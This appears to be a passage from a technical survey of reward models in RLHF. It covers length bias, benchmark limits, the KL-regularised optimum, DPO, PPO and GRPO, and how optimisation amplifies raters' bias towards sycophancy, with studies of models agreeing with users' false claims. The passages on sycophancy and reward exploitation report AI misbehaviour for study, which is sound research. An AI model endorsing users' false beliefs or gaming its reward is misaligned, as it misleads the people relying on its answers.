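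Length bias no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. An older model was no better than chance at picking the correct answer at normal length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the bias towards long answers, were less accurate when the correct answer was padded. The curation had overcorrected, and these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The bias can also reverse unintentionally. Li and colleagues used one recipe to train linear heads, which scored 99.8% on a length-sensitive test category in a small model and 19% in a larger one.

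Fein and colleagues partly fixed this without retraining. They averaged the network's internal activations separately for padded and concise answers, took the difference as a "length direction" and subtracted that component before computing the score. The method reduced biases about length, position and expressed uncertainty. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. The method did not work for sycophancy, probably because no single direction captures it.

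Removing one shortcut may strengthen another, since the features overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also increased the other. Building the reward from named criteria with readable weights is more transparent. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) did this with preferences from a language model told to follow a written constitution. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. Developers can see such a weight and prevent it from being positive, but only for faults included in the criteria.

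### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness

Reward benchmarks measure accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model gives the better output the higher score. Whether accuracy is a good basis for choosing a reward model depends on how the model is then used.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on a benchmark of questions, each with one good answer and three bad ones. They then used each model for best-of-N, which samples several outputs, here 16, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Benchmark accuracy correlated with the quality of the selected answers at 0.87. It was a much weaker guide to results with PPO. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on a set of tasks, and all the decent reward models that suited it raised that average to about 60, whether their benchmark score was 50 or 68. Reward models built on a different model lineage from the policy did considerably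 worse, including some with the highest benchmark scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on their spread. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three answers as well as 0, 0.5 and 1 do, but give the policy a weak training signal. They prove that as the variance of the reward over the policy's own outputs falls, the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

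Their experiment used a strong reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. A reward that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy more slowly than rewards that ranked about 65% of pairs correctly. Accuracy still matters, because the less accurate rewards stopped helping sooner and could eventually make the policy worse. In best-of-N, where only the order of the scores counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

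Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in the reasons they give for their verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. Reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of general ability, while the other kept improving. On one benchmark, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with a reason that did not match the reference, against 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In an illustrative case, a reward model prefers a reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because it uses bullet points, while the reference reason is its empathy. Two models are too few to show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the matches, so the measure partly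 reflects agreement with that one model.

Li and colleagues challenged benchmarks most directly in October 2026. They trained two heads on different subsets of their altered captions. The heads had similar accuracy on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but scored 72.0% and 78.4% on a test of spotting hallucinations. The head that was better at spotting hallucinations was worse at judging reasoning. When the team used their heads to choose among 16 candidate answers about images, benchmark accuracy did not predict which head would choose better.

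This need not contradict the correlation of 0.87. The 113 text models ranged from poor to excellent, and a benchmark can separate models that differ that much while failing to rank a few heads of similar quality. The heads were also tiny and had no human labels, so the result may not carry over to large reward models trained on preferences.

In a further test, Li and colleagues retrained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own outputs, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. The new head was 61.5% accurate on VL-RewardBench, down from 66.9% for the small model's earlier head. Yet the captions it selected had a hallucination rate 5.1 points below that of the policy's default captions, an improvement not seen with the earlier heads. The automatic check that labelled the training captions also measured this improvement. It only detects mentions of certain common objects that are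 absent from the picture, so it would miss a wrong colour or an invented action.

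## How a reward score changes what the model produces

The standard training objective weighs a high reward against the KL penalty for leaving the reference model. Staying close preserves the reference model's fluency and knowledge, and keeps the outputs similar to those that the reward model learned from. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

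Here y is an output sampled from the policy, E is the average over such outputs, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that are rare under the reference model. A larger β penalises this divergence more heavily.

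### The solution is a reweighted reference model

If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible outputs, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

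*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one sum, Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]. The definition of π* implies that r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for the reward cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

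Suppose that the reference model gives only three answers to the question about the South African president, and that the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. The solution for two values of β is then:

| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacob Zuma" | 0 | 60% | 35% | 1% |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 1 | 39% | 61% | 41% |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa", with advice to check a recent source | 2 | 1% | 4% | 58% |

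The best answer stays rare with the larger β because it started out rare, but it becomes the most common answer with the smaller β. The odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, because the constant also appears in Z(x) and cancels. Preference pairs cannot determine that constant, but the solution does not depend on it.

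Developers cannot compute π* directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers. Training methods therefore either approximate π* by sampling, as PPO does, or avoid computing Z(x), as DPO does.

### DPO: training on pairs without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the solution in reverse. If every reward function has a best policy, then a policy can also stand for a reward function, namely β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus the term β log Z(x). That last term is the same for both outputs in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so Z(x) drops out. The loss for a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l becomes

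−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the log-ratio of the two policies in place of the score. Minimising it trains the policy directly on the pairs, without using a separate reward model or sampling new outputs.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. A weight scales the update according to how far the policy is from ranking the pair correctly. At the start, the policy and reference model are identical, so the implied scores are equal and the weight is one half. As the preferred output's score rises above the rejected one's, the weight shrinks towards zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the language model degenerate.

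Because only the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs counts, the preferred output's probability can fall during training, as long as the rejected output's falls faster. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* and added a term that keeps the preferred answer's probability up. Their smaller model got stuck repeating a phrase in 6.7% of its image descriptions without the term and 0.6% with it.

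Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as PPO in tests of sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The two methods have the same ideal solution but can give different results when data are limited. According to Liu and colleagues, a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the Bradley–Terry assumptions fit badly, while DPO is most attractive when the policy network can represent the preferences well.

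### Text: one score spread over many tokens

The policy chooses each token of a 200-token answer separately, but the answer gets only one score, at the end. PPO uses another network, the *value network*, to divide the credit among the tokens. It predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the *advantage*. If a rater-trained reward model favours the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa", the predicted reward should drop as soon as the token for "Jacob" appears, and the update then lowers the probability of that token more than the probability of the harmless words before it.

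Wu and colleagues' survey describes how PPO subtracts a KL penalty, β log(π/π_ref), from the reward at every token, so an unusual word is penalised where it occurs. PPO also limits each update by comparing a token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once the ratio of the two moves beyond a set range in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. For example, if the limit is 20% and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% in that update brings no further improvement.

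For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective to reward the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text. This term helped the model keep more of its earlier abilities, but with it the reweighting formula no longer describes the optimum exactly.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the value network. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in the highest-scoring answer receives 1.41, including those in any false sentence the reward model failed to detect. Wu and colleagues estimate that GRPO roughly halves memory and compute compared with PPO.

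With a value network, PPO can in principle distinguish a good sentence from a bad one within the same answer, but only if the network predicts well. GRPO relies on averages over many answers instead. If false sentences appear as often in low-scoring answers as in high-scoring ones, the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out over time.

### Images: denoising steps, gradients and pairs

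Wu and colleagues describe text and image generation as the same kind of decision process, in which an action can be a token, a patch of pixels or a denoising step. Some image generators produce tokens that each represent a piece of the picture. PPO, GRPO and DPO apply to these generators almost unchanged, because the probability of the whole image is the product of its token probabilities.

DDPO, Black and colleagues' method for diffusion models, applies this to denoising steps. At each step, the network predicts the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from it. The probability of that draw depends only on its distance from the centre, so training can make the draw more or less likely according to the finished image's score. DPOK, Fan and colleagues' method, adds a KL penalty at each denoising step. The sum of these penalties is at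 least as large as the KL divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images, so keeping the steps close to the reference model also keeps the finished images close.

Many newer generators are *flow models*, in which each step from the starting noise to the picture has only one possible outcome. Training therefore has no step probabilities to adjust and no variation to learn from beyond the starting noise. Flow-GRPO adds random noise to each step and corrects the path so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step then has a probability that training can adjust, and GRPO can compare a group of images made for one prompt. Users often run the finished generator without the added noise, so the images they get can differ somewhat from those scored in training.

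Image generators can also be trained more directly, using the gradient of the reward score. Pixels vary continuously, so if the reward model is a neural network, training can compute how the score would change with each pixel, trace this back through the denoising steps and adjust the generator's weights accordingly. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, stops at a late denoising step, estimates the final picture from there and sends the gradient back through that step only. DRaFT sends it back through the whole chain or, to save memory, only the last few steps. Standard text models have no simple equivalent because they pick discrete tokens, and a chosen token does not change smoothly with small changes in the weights. Rafailov and colleagues note that this makes the objective non-differentiable.

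Methods that use the scorer's gradient can learn from fewer images than methods that use only the score, because the gradient shows how to change each part of an image to raise the score. However, they need a scorer with a usable gradient. Neither a person's click nor the size of a compressed image file provides one, but DDPO can use both because it needs only the score. Following the gradient also leads directly to any pixel changes that raise the score, including ones that no person would notice or like.

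Diffusion-DPO trains on stored pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. It uses denoising error in place of the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to compute for diffusion models. Training adds noise to both images and measures how accurately the policy and the reference model predict that noise. The loss falls as the policy's improvement over the reference model becomes larger for the preferred image than for the rejected one. The video experiments in *DenseDPO* used a loss of this kind.

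### Answers about images: which parts of the model change

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of features, a small connecting network converts these into input for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. The policy's probabilities cover only the text tokens. In PPO, GRPO and DPO, the image is part of the prompt, so it can affect the update only by changing the probability of the words. DPO can therefore lower its loss even if the model ignores the image, as long as the text alone separates preferred answers from rejected ones.

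Developers choose whether training changes how the model processes the image. The gradient can pass from the words through the language model and the connecting network into the vision encoder, but the encoder does not change if developers freeze it. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2025) lists seven open implementations that use PPO or GRPO. Four update the encoder, and three, including LLaVA-RLHF, freeze it.

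Song and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning while training all three parts. Both methods started from the same model and used the same 20,000 examples, but fine-tuning used only the preferred answers, while DPO used both the preferred and the rejected answers. With one mid-sized encoder, DPO scored 4.2 points higher on questions about charts and text in images and 2.4 points higher on other tasks that depend on visual detail. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the difference was marginal.

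Song and colleagues tested whether the encoder itself had changed by removing it from the model and training a simple classifier on its features. The classifier recognised 50.5% of ImageNet photographs after DPO and 48.5% after fine-tuning. The features from DPO were also slightly better for marking which part of an image belongs to which object. Based on gradient maps, Song and colleagues suggest that contrasting two answers focuses training on the visual details that distinguish them. In one example, both answers mention curtains on the window, but one describes a floral pattern and the other plain white. The DPO gradient concentrated on the parts of the image relevant to the question, while the fine-tuning gradient was more scattered.

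Fine-tuning did not use the rejected answers, so DPO had more information to learn from. More text alone does not explain DPO's advantage, because DPO with 3,000 pairs scored higher (60.4) than fine-tuning on 40,000 preferred answers (59.5). But when Song and colleagues kept only examples with short preferred answers, which suit fine-tuning better, DPO's average lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.8 in one model and from 1.7 to 0.5 in a larger one.

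The improved encoders were also frozen and each attached to a new language model. The average score was 52.4 with the original encoder, 54.6 with one whose training ended in fine-tuning, and 55.6 with one whose training ended in DPO. Most of the gain came from training the encoder with a language model at all, and DPO accounted for about a third of it.

A GRPO run gave similar results, beating fine-tuning by 3.1 points on average and by 1.9 points in the ImageNet test. Its rewards came from automatic checks, so it provides little evidence about human feedback. The comparison closest to ordinary RLHF used the released LLaVA-RLHF model, trained with PPO. It scored 3.2 points higher than a fine-tuned model on charts and text in images, even though its encoder was frozen. The two models differed in more than the training method, since PPO also used a larger reward model. Still, the result suggests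 that a vision-language model can improve on visual questions by making better use of the features its encoder already provides.

### Why nearly equal scores teach slowly

In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, the reward's contribution to the update is the average of

(r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that makes output y more probable. An output with an average score contributes nothing. If all the outputs that the policy is likely to write have nearly the same score, the contributions are all close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that waiting does not quickly solve the problem. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient cannot grow rapidly as training continues.

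Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that mainly penalises spelling mistakes gives varied scores to the outputs of a policy that often misspells words, but nearly equal scores to those of a policy that never does. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another. They found the same pattern when training several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models.

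The experiment with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy compared seven rewards. A reward's variance at the start of training had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in the true reward after one pass through the data. For accuracy on the policy's own outputs, the correlation was −0.28, although the seven included the accurate reward with compressed gaps. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward improved the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which separated the policy's outputs less clearly.

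High variance in a reward model's scores does not help if the scores are inaccurate. One of the public reward models produced the highest variance for every starting policy and the largest increase in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which should help when a reward model compresses all its scores evenly, but this also enlarges random errors by the same factor. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also held for GRPO.

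### Fresh outputs and stored pairs

PPO and GRPO train on outputs that the current policy has just generated, known as on-policy data. DPO usually trains on stored preference pairs, which may come from an earlier version of the policy or from other models. Reusing stored pairs takes less compute than generating new outputs, but the pairs may not include the mistakes the policy now makes or the answers it could realistically produce.

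For text, Razin and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on pairs of outputs from the policy to be trained with one trained only on pairs of stored outputs from other models. The second was more accurate on stored outputs (76.2% against 63.0%), so a benchmark made of other models' answers would have favoured it. But it was less accurate on the policy's own outputs (58.7% against 66.0%) and separated them less, with a reward variance of 0.31 against 0.63. Reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

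For vision-language models, Yang and colleagues studied the pairs used to train the policy, particularly corrected answers like those in RLHF-V. Correcting an answer isolates the error, but the policy may be very unlikely to write the corrected text itself. They count an answer as "on-policy" if it has a reasonable probability under the reference model, whoever wrote it, which is a looser definition than usual.

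Improbable answers are hard to learn. For example, a corrected answer of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.25 per token has a total probability of about 10^−60. If training raises the typical token probability to 0.4, the answer becomes about 10^20 times as probable. With β = 0.1, its implied reward rises by 4.7, and if the rejected answer's probability has not changed, the weight on this pair falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Training on the pair has then almost stopped, but the policy is still far more likely to use its old wording, which may have a typical token probability of 0.7.

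Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V correct the hallucinations in answers from the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, changing as little as possible. After ordinary DPO, the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers had hardly changed. They then added a fine-tuning step before DPO, training the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, and used the result as the new reference model. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended a similar step for text, fine-tuning on the preferred outputs first when the stored pairs come from an unknown model.

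The table shows the share of image descriptions with hallucinations on AMBER, a benchmark with detailed labels of the objects in each image. All the trained models used the same 4,800 examples.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| DPO only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 12.8% |

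Yang and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the key to DPO. The larger model's results support this, because DPO reduced hallucinations by 4.3 points on its own and by 8.6 points after fine-tuning. In the smaller model, DPO reduced them by about as much without fine-tuning (12.1 points) as after it (11.6), so the two steps may simply have added their separate benefits. The trained models also became more cautious and left out some details. The smaller model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the labelled objects, down from 51.6% originally. The corrections came from GPT-4V, so the experiment tests the training method with AI feedback rather than human feedback.

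The alternative is to label the better of two answers that the policy wrote itself. RLAIF-V did this with 16,000 examples and reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on the same smaller model. Its pairs match what the policy writes, but if both answers contain the same mistake, the policy cannot learn from the label to avoid it.

### Does training only reweight what the model could already produce?

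The formula for π* multiplies each output's existing probability, so an output that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore write that optimisation "can amplify but does not create" biases, and they look for the source of those biases in the learned reward.

Best-of-N fits this description most closely, because it leaves the network unchanged. Shapira and colleagues show that it multiplies the probability of each output by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher than that output. With N = 16, an output at the top of the range becomes 16 times as probable, and the probability of one in the middle falls almost to zero. No output can become more than N times as probable, so a behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million answers will still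 be very rare.

Policy training has no such limit. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so almost any output is one it "could already produce". With β = 0.1, a lead of 5 in reward multiplies the odds by about 5 × 10^21, enough for an answer with a probability of 10^−20 to become the usual one. In practice, PPO would first have to sample that answer, which would not happen in any realistic run. Training on fresh outputs is therefore limited by which answers are sampled, a much tighter constraint than the formula implies.

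The formula also treats each prompt separately, as if training could set every probability independently. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewarding careful wording in answers about medicine may also change answers about law, including on prompts for which no output was ever scored. Shapira and colleagues state that their formula describes an idealised policy, which PPO is designed to approximate when the network is flexible enough and training runs near convergence. However, developers often stop after a few passes through the data. The formula also doesn't cover the change in Song and colleagues' vision encoders, because it describes the probabilities of answers and not the features the model uses to produce them.

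Some training pipelines do introduce new material. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on GPT-4V's corrections, they directly raised the probability of sentences that GPT-4V had written. If a model trained this way shows a new behaviour, the cause may be the fine-tuning rather than the preference training that followed.

Training again with the updated model as the new reference increases the optimisation pressure, even if β stays the same. If each round reaches the ideal solution and uses the same reward, the exponents add up, so after k rounds the result is the original model reweighted with β/k. Outputs that were too rare to appear in the first round may also appear in the second, where raters can judge them and training can build on them.

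Christiano and colleagues, for example, taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which an untrained robot moving at random would hardly ever complete. The researchers kept comparing new clips as the robot learned, so they could reward partial progress until it could complete a full backflip. Each update only made some of the robot's existing movements more likely, but samples from the untrained policy would not have shown what it would learn.

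## How optimisation amplifies a bias of the raters

A slight preference among raters can become near-constant behaviour in the model trained on their choices. *Amplification* is the growth, under optimisation, of a behaviour that the reward favours because raters favoured it. It is easy to confuse with overoptimisation, in which the reward model's scores rise while people judge the outputs to be getting worse. Amplification can happen even when the scores predict the raters' choices perfectly, and the raters may be pleased with the result.

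The best-studied case is sycophancy in text models. Shapira and colleagues count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user has stated or implied. If the model would give the same wrong answer without any hint from the user, the fault is a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy. They argue that the raters' bias can pass to the reward model and then to the policy, but that each step occurs only under certain conditions.

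### From the raters' choices to the reward

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. The starting model might write an answer that agrees, or one that explains that muscle cannot turn into fat. Only mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, can show whether raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' tilt towards agreement as the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair, taken over the answers that the starting model writes. If raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the tilt is about 0.5.

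Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs even when the tilt is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average log-odds is −0.09, because the tenth answer's large negative log-odds outweigh the small positive log-odds of the other nine.

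Raters who favour agreement reward responses that match the user's view, whatever that view is. If half the users in a dataset claim that a diet works and half claim that it doesn't, these raters reward agreement with each user. Balancing the data between the two sides of a debate therefore doesn't remove the bias.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might lean this way because an agreeing answer can feel more supportive, even to a rater who does not share the belief, or because the rater may hold the same misconception as the user. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters. Nobody has reported a direct test of this conjecture.

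The reward model learns the tilt from the raters' choices. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting answers by exactly the tilt. If the fit is imperfect, the gap can shrink or even reverse, but Shapira and colleagues prove a lower limit on it. For example, if the true and predicted win rates in mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a tilt of 0.5 still produces a gap of at least 0.28.

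### When optimisation raises agreement

The last step uses the reweighting formula for the ideal policy. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The policy's rate of agreement is the average of A · exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers, divided by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. Subtracting the original rate gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

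Z is always positive, so optimisation raises agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/β) under the reference model. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small β here.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by M₁/M₀, where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and M₀ is the average among correcting ones. Under light optimisation pressure (a large β), agreement becomes more likely if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less likely if they have a lower one. Under heavy pressure (a small β), a few very high-scoring answers can dominate M₁ or M₀ because the exponential gives them so much weight.

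Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower β, can therefore reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the best 1% score 3. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time would agree 49% of the time at β = 1, but only about 1% of the time at β = 0.25, because almost all its answers would then be corrections that score 3.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but uses a power of each answer's rank in place of exp(r/β). If every agreeing answer outscored every correction by just 0.01, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

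### A worked example

In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the reward gap is 0.5, and optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β). This factor is 1.6 at β = 1, 2.7 at β = 0.5 and 148 at β = 0.1.

| Agreement with the false claim before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
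| 30% | 41% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 60% |

A model that initially agreed half the time would agree 62% of the time at β = 1, the same rate at which the raters chose agreement. With a smaller β, it would agree more often than the raters chose agreement. Repeated rounds act like a smaller β, so five ideal rounds at β = 0.5 would also raise the agreement rate from 30% to 98%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the change in agreement is proportional to the starting rate times one minus that rate, and conclude that there is effectively no amplification when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge, regardless of the user's view. The second row of the table supports this at β = 0.5 but not at β = 0.1. A low starting rate keeps agreement low only if it is much smaller than the inverse of the multiplier, which is 1/148 at β = 0.1. A model that initially agreed in one answer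 per million would still agree only about 0.015% of the time at that β.

If a model agrees in 1% of its answers before training, best-of-16 could raise that rate to 15% at most, the chance that at least one of the 16 samples agrees. Real training could find these rare answers because a run samples many thousands of outputs.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from a user to factual questions. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

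The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models.

The team next split the prompts by the direction of this tilt and applied best-of-N to a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on those where it favoured correction. The tilt measured on one model's instructed answers therefore predicted how another model's ordinary answers would change, which is more informative than the expected result that selecting by a score that favours agreement tends to select agreement. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its fine-tuned starting point, but a single pair of models cannot show that the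 measured tilt was the cause.

The use of instructed answers weakens the estimate of 30–40%. The instruction to support the user also told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, so agreeing answers may have sounded warmer and more certain. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, and reward models can penalise expressions of uncertainty even in correct answers. Some questions also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

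Larger and newer reward models still favour wrong answers that users suggest, but some do so much more often than others. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model had judged correctly and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested that answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, an older DeBERTa model switched in 55% of cases. Three newer models with 8 billion parameters switched in 22%, 24% and 50% of cases.

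### Must preference training produce sycophancy?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) argues that training on human preferences inevitably produces sycophancy. According to Cheng, a choice between two answers combines accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities into one label. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, so the label also reflects agreement, and no amount of preference data can remove this effect. Cheng calls sycophancy "not a fixable bug" of such training and proposes asking people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. The paper contains no experiments and cites Shapira and colleagues in support.

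Their results do not support such a strong claim. The reward favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts, and optimisation then reduced sycophancy. Cheng is right that adding more labels of the same kind does not remove a bias that raters share. But the covariance can be positive or negative, and developers have to measure its sign for each reward model and set of prompts.

Training can still amplify agreement with false claims when the reward favours correction on most prompts, and an average over many prompts can hide most of this amplification. Suppose a model initially agrees with false claims 30% of the time on every prompt, and that agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction on 35% of prompts and 0.5 less on the rest. At β = 1, average agreement falls slightly, to 28%. At β = 0.1, the average is 35%, only modestly above its starting value, even though the model now agrees almost always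 on the first group of prompts and almost never on the second.

### What happened in trained models

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation could make a model either less or more likely to go along with users. They used the reward model for Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model. The chosen answers conformed less to users' beliefs about factual questions and repeated fewer of users' mistakes, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. But during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 itself, the model increasingly repeated users' mistakes and adjusted its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it.

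The covariance result implies that the same reward model can have opposite effects, because the covariance depends on the prompts and what the starting model writes. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

The researchers also added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model scored. Best-of-N sampling consistently selected less sycophantic answers with this change than without it, so the reward model's selections could be improved without further training.

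The same paper is often quoted for its finding that the reward model scored sycophantic answers above truthful ones 95% of the time. The truthful answers were corrections without explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a related reward model. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but they scored lower 45% of the time on the most convincing misconceptions. Crowdworkers who had not written the false claims and could not look anything up also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, so raters can reward sycophancy even when it is directed at someone else.

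More recent studies disagree about how much preference training adds to sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests of sycophancy on three open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The opinion test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with the views in a user's self-description. ELEPHANT measures how readily a model responds to requests for personal advice by validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting the user's framing. The table shows the scores before and after preference training.

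| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Opinions (Perez) | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Scores rose in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Across all nine, the average change was only about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores on ELEPHANT much more, by 27 to 35 points. In OLMo 3, the biggest later increase on the opinion test, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came after preference training, during a stage that used automatically checked rewards.

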